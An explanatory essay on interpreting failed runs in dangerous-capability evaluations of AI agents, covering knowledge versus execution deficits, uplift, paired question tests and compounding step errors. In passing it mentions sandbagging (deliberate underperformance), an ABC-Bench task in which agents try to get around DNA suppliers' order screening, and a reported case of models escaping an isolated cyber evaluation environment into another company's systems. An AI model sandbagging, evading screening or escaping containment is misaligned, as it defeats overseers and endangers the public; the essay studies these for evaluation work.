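# When an AI agent fails a harmful task: telling missing knowledge from failed execution

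## What a failed run is taken to show, and where the inference breaks

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, gets the result, and chooses again until it finishes, stops or runs out of budget. The prompts, tools, memory handling and control code around the model are its scaffold, which some writers call a harness. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its log, or transcript, is the full record of the instructions, the model's messages, and each tool call and its result. The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators repeat runs and report a pass rate, the share of runs that succeed.

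AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test whether an agent could carry out a harmful task, such as a cyberattack, by itself. They give the agent a goal in a closed simulation of the target and don't help it. The strictest measure is end-to-end success, which means the agent finishes the whole task in one run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report published with that family of models, includes two such results from UK AISI. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the family, finished a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 runs. It never finished a second simulation, which had 23 steps and more security measures, although it reached step 21 in 3 of 10 runs. Its pass rate on the second simulation was zero, the same as for a model that fails at step one.

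### How a low score becomes a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. For AI models, the simplest kind rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe even without safeguards because it lacks a dangerous capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes developers as relying primarily on this kind of argument, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) forecasts that it will lose its central place once models cross dangerous thresholds. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the company would typically use dangerous-capability tests to argue that a model lacks the capabilities required for misuse and therefore needs no mitigations.

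In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out how failed tasks can support the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Evaluators break this claim into risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target, and then choose proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful activity. In the template, "cannot uplift" means that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. A score below the apprentice's level on the proxy tasks supports the claim that the model cannot uplift. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must still fail after fine-tuning (further training) on the proxy tasks, and that this failure must imply failure at the harmful strategy. Evaluators can also argue indirectly, as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains,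 by showing that the model lacks a skill the dangerous action is assumed to require.

With the side conditions left out, as they often are in summaries of test results, the reasoning is short:

1. The agent failed the task.
2. So the model cannot do the task.
3. So the model gives people no significant help with the task.

We can call the inference from "failed" to "cannot" the capability step, and the inference from "cannot" to "no significant help" the uplift step. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have. Each step relies on an assumption that a pass rate does not establish.

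### Three failures with the same score

Suppose an agent fails a harmless task in three separate runs. It gets a folder with a household's twelve monthly electricity bills and must find which of several tariffs would have been cheapest.

In one run the agent does not know that tariffs include a daily standing charge, so it compares unit prices alone. This is a knowledge deficit: the model lacks subject-specific facts, methods or judgement. In another run the agent explains standing charges correctly and reads every bill, then loses track of two months and adds up only ten. This is an execution deficit: the model has adequate subject knowledge but fails through tool errors, lost context, uncorrected slips or poor planning. In the remaining run the agent names the right tariff, but the grading program accepts only the tariff's code number. This is an evaluation fault, a failure produced by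 the test itself. Other evaluation faults include a broken tool, a budget too small for the task, or a refusal scored as inability.

All three runs score zero, and repeating them a hundred times would only make that zero more precise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass/fail score discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind the outcome, so a low score may come from a gap in the model or from a bottleneck in the scaffold. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of agents, where a single score does not show whether the team had no capable member or never passed the question to the member who could answer it. The difference between the tariff runs appears only in their logs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) list checking whether an evaluation worked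 as intended as one purpose of reading logs in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

### From "failed" to "cannot"

The capability step assumes that the test worked and that the evaluators got the model's best effort. Both assumptions fail often enough to matter.

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a widely used benchmark in which an agent plays an airline's customer service desk, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow; eight had ambiguous instructions; eight had faults in the database or the grading. Once they dropped these tasks, the average chance that a model would pass a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 frontier models. Their search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults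 that raise them. Still, faulty tasks can hide about half of what a benchmark is meant to measure. Refusals are a particular concern in harmful-task tests because developers train models to refuse such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which models refused outright or stopped engaging without explanation, and the scoring counted both as failures.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or budget. Goemans and colleagues distinguish "prosaic underelicitation", in which the evaluators did not try hard enough, from sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. A test about amateurs may need only modest elicitation, while a test about well-resourced attackers calls for the best known scaffolds and fine-tuning, until no spurious failures remain and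 further work brings little improvement. Shah and colleagues argue that it is naive to conclude that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model because its developer could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. In one set of cyber tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept climbing over several orders of magnitude as the agents used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Failure on such a task shows only that the agent could not complete it with the tokens it was given.

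It is harder to say how many failures are execution deficits. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures by the part of the agent's work in which they arose. In reports from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, 65.5% of failures arose in carrying out actions, such as tool calls and file handling, and 10.8% in reasoning. In records from the research literature, the shares were 17.4% and 27.7%. Programmers file bug reports when software breaks, so the GitHub sample is weighted towards that kind of failure, and neither sample is specific to harmful tasks. The figures give evaluators good reason to look for execution deficits, but they aren't a basis for estimating how many there will be.

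Removing evaluation faults helps only partly. The benchmark *From Evidence to Action* (2026) excludes runs ruined by infrastructure failures from its scored results, but it counts incorrect decisions, invalid tool calls and budgets exhausted by the agent as failures. This rule is sound for ranking agents, but it doesn't distinguish a bad decision from a malformed command, since both score zero.

### From "cannot" to "no help"

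Even if the evaluators have done all this well and the model cannot finish the task alone, it does not follow that the model gives a person no uplift, because the two can divide the work. A householder who knows nothing about tariffs can notice that the agent's tariff comparison covers only ten months, ask for the other two, and have the right answer a minute later.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define a ratio that makes the gap plain:

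U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people working with the model, and H is their performance without it, with web search and other ordinary tools allowed in both cases. A U of 1 means no uplift. The formula does not include the agent's solo score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 novices in 100 finish a task alone, 20 in 100 finish it with the model, and the agent by itself never does. Then U is 4, though the agent would have scored zero in a solo evaluation. If no novice can finish unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest scrutiny. That can happen even when the agent also fails every run, because novices working with the model may finish a task that neither can finish alone.

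They do want the agent's solo score measured, alongside the scores of people working alone and people working with the model, to show whether a team succeeded by collaborating or because a person passed on the model's finished answer.

How much a model helps an actor depends on what the actor already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a partly built ladder, with rungs of expertise, money, equipment and access. AI can add missing rungs. An autonomous test measures whether the model can supply nearly the whole ladder, while a trained expert may lack just one rung. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, similarly concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some actors, including laboratory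 experts with little computing experience, despite important limitations in judgement and communication. CSIS notes that trials with people have had mixed results, with large gains in writing laboratory protocols but no significant gain in completing the laboratory work.

A model can also fall below an official threshold and still provide significant help. The Next Web's news report *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its trigger for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant actors but do not meet the new trigger.

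### An AI alone, or a person with an AI

Whether an execution deficit counts as a safety margin depends on the threat. When the threat is an AI acting alone, nobody is there to restore what it forgot or pull it out of a loop, so lost context limits it as much as missing knowledge would, at least until someone builds a better scaffold. When the threat is a person using the AI, that person can often supply the lost fact or restart the stalled step.

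This division concerns who does the work, whereas the more familiar one between misuse and misalignment, as Shah and colleagues draw it, concerns who has the bad intent. A criminal who starts an agent and walks away is misusing it, but the AI still works alone, so its tendency to get stuck protects the victim. If the criminal checks in every hour, much of that protection may disappear. Threats from autonomously acting AI, which Goemans and colleagues called speculative in 2024 and left to later work, are no longer speculative. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

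Under OpenAI's risk thresholds, one set of failed runs can bear differently on the two threats. The "Critical" level for cybersecurity describes a model that develops serious attacks "without human intervention", or carries out novel ones given only a high-level goal. The "High" level below it includes any model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a large computing budget and set it to look for weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software. The model found credible leads and parts of attacks but never produced a complete one. OpenAI took this result as evidence against Critical and for High. Using the failures as evidence against Critical is defensible because that threshold is largely about autonomy. They could not have shown that the model was harmless in skilled hands, and OpenAI did not claim they did. OpenAI had no definitive evidence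 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached High, but applied the High safeguards anyway because it could not rule that level out.

### Why failure still counts as evidence

A failed run is still evidence of inability to the extent that an incapable model would fail more often than a capable one. Suppose a test is rough enough that a capable model fails 60% of its runs, while an incapable one always fails. A single failure then multiplies the odds of inability by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and ten independent failures multiply them by about 165. But the failures may not be independent. If the scaffold drops old messages in every run, the ten failures share one cause and may provide little more evidence than one.

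Knowledge and execution also tend to improve together. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research in which scores on safety benchmarks track general capability, and a model that is poor at long tasks will often be poor at the subject as well. But the correlation is loose. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, or a version of it with its refusals removed, set records on several expert-level biology tests but made smaller gains on tasks that an agent has to carry out.

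A harder objection is that some apparent execution failures are really knowledge failures. An agent that repeats a failing command may not know what else to try, and one that forgets a result may never have understood that it mattered. OpenAI's diagnosis of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this view. OpenAI says the main bottleneck was judgement about which leads were worth pursuing in depth and how to develop them, rather than breadth of search. A novice partner could hardly supply that judgement. OpenAI adds that people or programs supervised and redirected these research campaigns over time, so some steering was apparently available and did not solve the problem. An expert partner might have done better, but the test did not include one.

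METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, warns that evaluators can underestimate a model's capabilities if they count spurious failures as real, and overestimate them if they dismiss real failures as spurious.

### The order of work

An evaluator needs several checks to draw a defensible conclusion from a failed run, and their order matters because each leaves fewer explanations for the next to test. The evaluator first tests the model's subject knowledge separately from autonomous work, and calculates how much small errors at each step would lower success on a long task even for a model that knows its subject. The evaluator then sorts the logs by cause of failure. Because a plausible reading of a log can be wrong, the next check is to change the suspect step and rerun from there. Before accepting the low score, the evaluator also repairs the scaffold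 and tries a larger budget.

If the agent still fails, the evaluator scores its intermediate results and restarts it from correct ones to see which parts of the task it can do. Because the autonomous test left out the human user, the evaluator also measures how much human help the agent needs to finish and considers which of its weaknesses a human partner could make up for. Finally, the evaluator writes up the finding, stating the threat, kind of user and amount of help it applies to.

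## Testing subject knowledge separately from autonomous work

The agent that did not know about standing charges and the agent that lost two electricity bills both scored zero on the tariff task. Asking each agent a few questions outside the run would tell them apart, because only the first agent would get a question about standing charges wrong.

Evaluators can pair each agent task with a test of the knowledge it requires. They start from a correct solution, list the subject-specific facts, methods and judgements it uses at each stage, and write several questions on each. They leave out general computer skills, such as opening a file, because those belong to execution. They then ask the same model the questions in fresh conversations, without the agent's long message history. If the agent keeps failing at one stage, they can check how well the model answers questions about that stage.

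### What each kind of question can show

Multiple-choice questions with one right answer are the easiest to write and grade. They measure recognition, since the right answer is among the options, and a model that knows nothing can still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Memorisation can also inflate the score. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions with and without AI. A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, posted in full online. Such questions may also be in a model's training data.

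Some newer benchmarks make it harder to guess correctly. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. There are 16 possible selections with four statements and 1,024 with ten. This format still tests recognition, but random guesses rarely succeed.

An open question has no answer choices, so the model must produce the answer itself. Grading takes more work, because a person or another model has to decide whether the answer is good enough.

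To test judgement, evaluators can show the model a flawed plan, such as a tariff comparison that leaves out the standing charge, and ask what is wrong with it. They should mix in sound plans too, since a model that objects to everything would otherwise score perfectly. Spotting a mistake on request does not show that the model would notice it unprompted during a run. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) planted corrupted input files in ten ordinary biological data analysis tasks, and the agent noticed them in seven. An evaluator could show the model the corrupted files from the other three tasks on their own. If it then spotted the corruption, it had the knowledge and failed to apply it during the run.

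VCT consists largely of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, which describe a symptom and ask for the cause. They test practical know-how that textbooks often leave out, but a written answer cannot show tacit skill, such as steady technique at the bench.

The question closest to the agent's own work describes a state and asks for the next step. For instance, the evaluator might write, "The folder holds twelve bills and you have totals for ten of them. What do you do next?" An agent that lost track of two bills in its run will probably answer correctly, because the question supplies the information it had lost. But the evaluator has already picked out the relevant facts, which is part of the skill the task requires.

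### How much of the gap is missing knowledge

One objection to paired tests is that question sets overstate usable knowledge. If a model recognises facts that it cannot recall when it needs them, part of the gap between its knowledge score and its agent score is due to missing knowledge. Evidence from cybersecurity gives this objection considerable support.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, studied hacking competitions in which players look for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. They extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from players' published solutions and used a language model to turn each into a single-choice question with four options and an open-ended question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 87.8% of the single-choice questions right but only 50.7% of the open-ended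 ones. Guessing explains little of this drop, because even if GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't know, it would have had to recognise about 84% of the answers to score 87.8%. Five undergraduate players who answered a sample of the questions had a similar drop, from 63.3% to 32.7%, although they had only two hours for 120 questions.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 87.8% on multiple-choice questions with a success rate of 19.5% on actual challenges, and concludes that knowledge scores do not imply the ability to solve tasks. The score on open questions, where the model must produce an answer rather than choose one, falls between the two, about 37 points below the multiple-choice score and 31 points above the success rate on challenges.

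Even those 31 points may partly reflect missing knowledge because, as Ji and colleagues observe, a player needs knowledge both to find a weakness and to exploit it. If GPT-4o could produce each piece of knowledge about half the time, and having one made the other no more likely, it would have both for about 26% of challenges (0.507 × 0.507), not far above 19.5%. This estimate is rough, because having one piece probably does make the other more likely and nobody matched the questions one to one with the challenges. Still, the headline pair of 87.8% and 19.5% is not enough to establish that GPT-4o failed mostly through poor execution.

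The logs that Ji and colleagues read give better evidence of execution deficits. Agents often picked the right technique but failed because they lacked a software library, could not install it, or did not debug their own script. One agent identified the right approach to a puzzle but ran out of time without using a public database that would have helped. That case is harder to classify because an experienced player would know about the database, and the agent may not have.

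Evaluators should compare agent results with scores on open and next-step questions, and be wary of a gap that appears only against multiple-choice scores. Knowledge that a model can recognise but not produce can still help a partner who can suggest the right options, though that partner would usually have to be an expert.

Question sets can also be too easy or too general. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on four cybersecurity question sets and several kinds of agent task. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 61% and 87% on the question sets. It solved 28% of the challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of professional hacking competitions, and 60% of a set of simulated-network exercises, so the gap between its question and agent scores depends heavily on the agent task. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that anyone can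 download, averaged 72% on the questions against GPT-5's 73%, but solved only 10% of the Cybench challenges.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B may still differ in knowledge as well as in skill at execution. On the largest question set, all five models scored between 87% and 89%, which leaves little room for a difference in knowledge to appear. Two of the four sets also concern threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), which isn't the main thing a competition player needs. The researchers work for a security company that entered its own models, but the comparison between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B doesn't depend on those.

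Fa and colleagues avoided the mismatch in subject by using the same task for both tests. They gave each model the same instructions and data as in the agent run but asked only for a plan, which another model graded from 1 to 5. Across models, plan quality and the share of the task completed had a correlation of 0.61, so differences in planning account for about 37% of the variation in completion. Fa and colleagues conclude that weak agent skills are the main bottleneck for open-weight models (those with public parameters). That may be right, as some of these models got stuck in loops of failed corrections or stopped early in a sample of logs. But open-weight models also tended to write worse plans, so missing knowledge probably explains some of their shortfall.

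### Biology scores beside expert baselines

Biology has better comparisons with human experts. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on VCT, even on questions in their own specialities. Developers have since tested individual models on both VCT's successors and agent tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models on question sets and on two agent tasks from ABC-Bench.

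Those tasks and the human scores come from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). In Fragment Design, an agent plans how to build a DNA sequence from shorter pieces. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent can get around the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The table gives Beam's results, with expert scores for the agent tasks.

| Test | Format | Beam | Human experts | Beam's rank among 13 |
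|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Select all true statements | 61% | Median below 31% | 1 |
| VCT, text-only questions | Select all true statements | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 48.5% | Median below 33% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | Open answers | 37.9% | Mean below 14% | 8 |
| Fragment Design | Agent task | 82.1% | Mean 33% | 11 |
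| Screening Evasion | Agent task | 27.9% | Mean 22% | 11 |

Beam's ranks exaggerate the difference between what it knows and what it can do. It came first on HPCT, the pathogen knowledge test, and eleventh on both agent tasks. But five models finished within one percentage point of each other on HPCT, and Beam led GLM-5.2 by 0.3 points. Beam was strong compared with people on both HPCT and Fragment Design, where it scored far above the experts' mean under a stricter rule. Reflection AI gave no partial credit, while Liu and colleagues did.

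Beam's Fragment Design failures do look like problems of consistency. It solved each of the ten sequences at least once in three attempts, so it did not lack the method. Screening Evasion is harder to interpret. Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best attempts on each sequence averaged 51.6%. Reflection AI attributes the uneven results to Beam inconsistently choosing and executing the strategies that its graders recognised. Choosing a strategy takes subject judgement, which laboratory questions about pathogens do not measure. Liu and colleagues also found this task the hardest for models. No published protocol exists for it, and they conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at using their knowledge on novel problems. Part of Beam's low score may therefore come from missing knowledge that none of the question sets covered.

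ABC-Bench also shows that agent scores don't always trail knowledge scores. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, and every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. The experts were biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and they had up to five hours per task without AI help. Their scores partly reflect execution failures, because they lost points to programming errors as well as biological ones, even though Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring. Experts would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing code.

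The experts' scores also varied widely. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 0.75 on Fragment Design, which was more than twice the experts' mean but only at their 58th percentile. To judge whether a model matches a capable specialist, an evaluator should look at the whole spread of human scores.

### What makes a pair fair

The surest way to make the questions cover the same subject matter as the agent task is to write them from the task's solution. Both tests should also use the same model version and settings. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before release, they cautioned that an updated version might give different results. That early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their agents before the final scoring. Formatting problems in question sets need correcting too. Reflection AI found that some models copied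 a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the grading program miss valid answers, and corrected for it across all models.

Both tests should give the model the same chance to reason. For its chemistry questions, Reflection AI took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, without letting it write anything first. A score from this method could understate the knowledge the model can use when it reasons at length, as it can in an agent run.

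The number of attempts also affects the comparison between knowledge and agent scores. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a code-writing model, pairs a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with agent tasks that count as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. That rule is realistic for an attacker who can try again, but it raises the agent score. When US AISI tested o1, the model solved 35% of Cybench tasks on an average attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts. Comparing a ten-attempt agent score with a single-attempt question score makes the gap between knowledge and execution look smaller than it is.

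Refusals can distort a paired comparison in either direction. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of their scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero for models working alone on a long virology task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of its Fragment Design attempts and scored 1.00 on the rest; with refusals counted as zero, its score would have been below 0.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.91 on Fragment Design but refused every Screening Evasion attempt, so it has no capability result on that task. If a model answers general questions but refuses the matching agent task, counting refusals as failures will make it look as though it has high knowledge but poor execution.

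Time-outs also need a consistent rule. Beam ran out of time in two of its 30 Fragment Design attempts after repeatedly calling a tool with wrong arguments, and Reflection AI excluded both from the score. A comparison of knowledge with execution should count both as failures of execution, which lowers Beam's result from 82.1% to 76.7%.

Finally, human experts should take both tests, preferably the same people for each. If they answer the questions well but fail the agent task, the task may demand unusual programming skill or too much work for the time allowed, and a model's failure on it is weaker evidence about the model's abilities. Published baselines rarely allow this comparison. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a science background did the written tests, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds did the agentic ones. People and models also worked under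 different conditions. Experts could spend 15 to 30 minutes on a question and use any resource except AI or colleagues, while the models answered without worked examples. An evaluator can reduce this difference by also testing models on the questions with web search, which many agent tasks allow.

### Reading the four combinations

With a fair pair, an evaluator can sort each model and task into one of four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to the human experts whose skill the threat requires, because a model can rank last among its competitors and still outperform all of those experts.

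| Knowledge | Agent success | Most likely reading | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can do the task alone | Leaked answers, or a way around the grader |
| High | Low | Execution deficit | Easy or off-subject questions, refusals, broken tools, small budget |
| Low | High | The agent found the knowledge during the run, or did not need it | Off-subject questions, refusals, over-strict grading |
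| Low | Low | Knowledge deficit, perhaps with an execution deficit as well | Refusals or weak elicitation on both tests |

An inability argument fails if the model scores high on both tests. The argument has the most support when the model scores low on both, but those scores are weak evidence about its execution, because an agent that chooses the wrong method never shows whether it could carry out the right one.

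A model can answer knowledge questions poorly and still succeed as an agent, so an evaluator who skipped the agent tests for every model with weak answers would miss these cases. Fa and colleagues found a mild example in Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote weaker plans than other leading models but still completed more than 90% of the required steps. Their grading put evidence of completion ahead of numerical accuracy, so the agent score may be somewhat too high.

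When a model scores high on subject knowledge but low as an agent, the two scores support opposite conclusions about risk. The model has the subject knowledge that a novice often lacks, and the novice may be able to fix whatever stops the agent.

Liu and colleagues saw a small, harmless example of this in the laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote scripts for a robot that joins pieces of DNA, using a standard kit, while a person ran each script and passed back any error messages. The model usually got the chemistry right but the software commands slightly wrong, and it corrected each error after seeing the message once. All three experiments worked, which was better than the model did alone in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect it did worse alone because it did not always check its scripts in the simulator it had.

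## How small errors at each step lower success on long tasks

In the robot experiments, a person passed error messages back to o4-mini. An agent that works alone on a long task has many more chances to make a mistake, and often nobody points it out. A model can therefore know its subject, rarely make a mistake at any one step, and still fail most of its runs.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of reading each of the twelve electricity bills correctly. If a mistake on one bill makes a mistake on another no more likely, the chance of reading all twelve correctly is 0.97 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 69%. For a task with n necessary steps and a probability p of getting each one right,

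P(success) = p^n

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p = 0.99, s falls to 0.5 at just under 69 steps, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 69-step task slightly less than half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as its baseline.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at which success falls below half | Success over 32 steps | Success over 100 steps |
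|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3% | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 14 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 23 | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 69 | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 97% | 90% |

Halving the error rate at each step roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can finish half the time. A low score on a long task is therefore weak evidence of safety, because small improvements at each step can raise it sharply. Over 32 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases the share of runs an agent finishes from about one in five to nearly three in four.

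The formula holds only if every step is necessary, the steps are independent and equally hard, and any mistake ruins the run. The success rate per step, p, also depends on what the evaluator counts as a step. One step with a 97% success rate is about the same as two smaller steps with 98.5% each, so a per-step success rate means little without a description of the step.

### Repairing errors along the way

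An agent with p = 0.97 finishes a 32-step task alone in about 38% of runs. If a person watches the agent and repairs half of its errors as they happen, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 3% to 1.5% per step, and success rises to 0.985^32, or about 62%. If the person repairs nine errors in ten, the rate falls to 0.3% and success rises to about 91%.

The numbers are invented, but they show how little repair work can be enough. The agent makes 32 × 0.03 errors in an average run, so the person only has to fix about one error per run and can leave the rest to the agent. The calculation assumes that the person spots the error at once, knows the right fix and introduces no new errors.

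Wang and colleagues model repair that takes time. At any moment a run is clean, carrying an error, or beyond rescue. Each step can move it from one state to another with these probabilities:

| State before the step | Clean afterwards | Carrying an error afterwards | Failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Carrying an error | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the error rate, r the recovery rate and b the rate at which an unrepaired error becomes fatal. When r is zero, the chance that a run ends clean is (1 − q)^n, the same as in the basic formula. For illustration, Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 and follow the run for 100 steps. About 5% of runs end clean without recovery, compared with about 60% when r is 0.25.

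With the same values and r at 0.25, about 79% of runs of the 32-step task end with no unrepaired error, compared with 38% without recovery. At these rates, an error has a five-in-six chance of being repaired before it becomes fatal, since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 5/6. If five in six errors were repaired immediately, the figure would be 85%. It is lower with delayed repair because some runs end before an error has been repaired.

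Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering questions. In the 88 runs with comparable step counts, the error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run ended, but agents rarely acted on it. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error.

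These figures suggest a low recovery rate, but they can't be used to estimate r. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run where the agent corrected its errors and succeeded. In some of the failed runs, the agent did fix earlier, unrelated errors. A language model did the classification, and the researchers had no human agreement scores to report.

### An experiment that supplies the knowledge and the plan

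The arithmetic shows that a knowledgeable agent could fail through small slips. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether real models do, using a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model didn't need to know the numbers beforehand or decide which word to look up next.

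The experiment used seven open-weight models from two families: Qwen3, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, so they could evidently do what each step required. Even so, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns for Qwen3-32B, the best model. That implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn. With a constant 99% accuracy, the share would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

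The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. Badly formatted answers were not the main cause of failure. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although most of the smaller ones could do a single step almost perfectly.

Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which suggests that a long history is itself a problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect "self-conditioning", meaning that a model that sees its own past mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but wrong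 answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed to get through 15 turns without one. It then makes recovery harder.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after earlier ones, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Dropping older turns from the history helped a model that did not reason first. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, because the checking used up space in the prompt and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

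In another test, the models had to add a whole list of numbers in one reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than six numbers, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are among the largest open-weight models. With reasoning, the limits were far higher:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
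|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,750 additions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column comes from applying the basic formula to their results. GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, yet both would look perfect on a test of single additions.

The experiment shows that models can fail a long task even when they have the knowledge and the plan. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in realistic work. An agent with a command line could write a short program to add the numbers and avoid most of the errors. Real tasks also offer many possible actions and more than one good plan. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it in GAIA (questions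 that require research and tools), 33% in WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Under the basic formula, an agent that has made no mistake so far is as likely to fail at step 30 as at step 3. Statisticians who study how long things last call this chance the hazard: the probability of failing at the next moment, given no failure until then. In general, the chance of surviving N steps is

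S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

where λ₁ is the hazard at the first step, λ₂ at the second, and so on. If all the hazards equal 1 − p, this becomes p^N.

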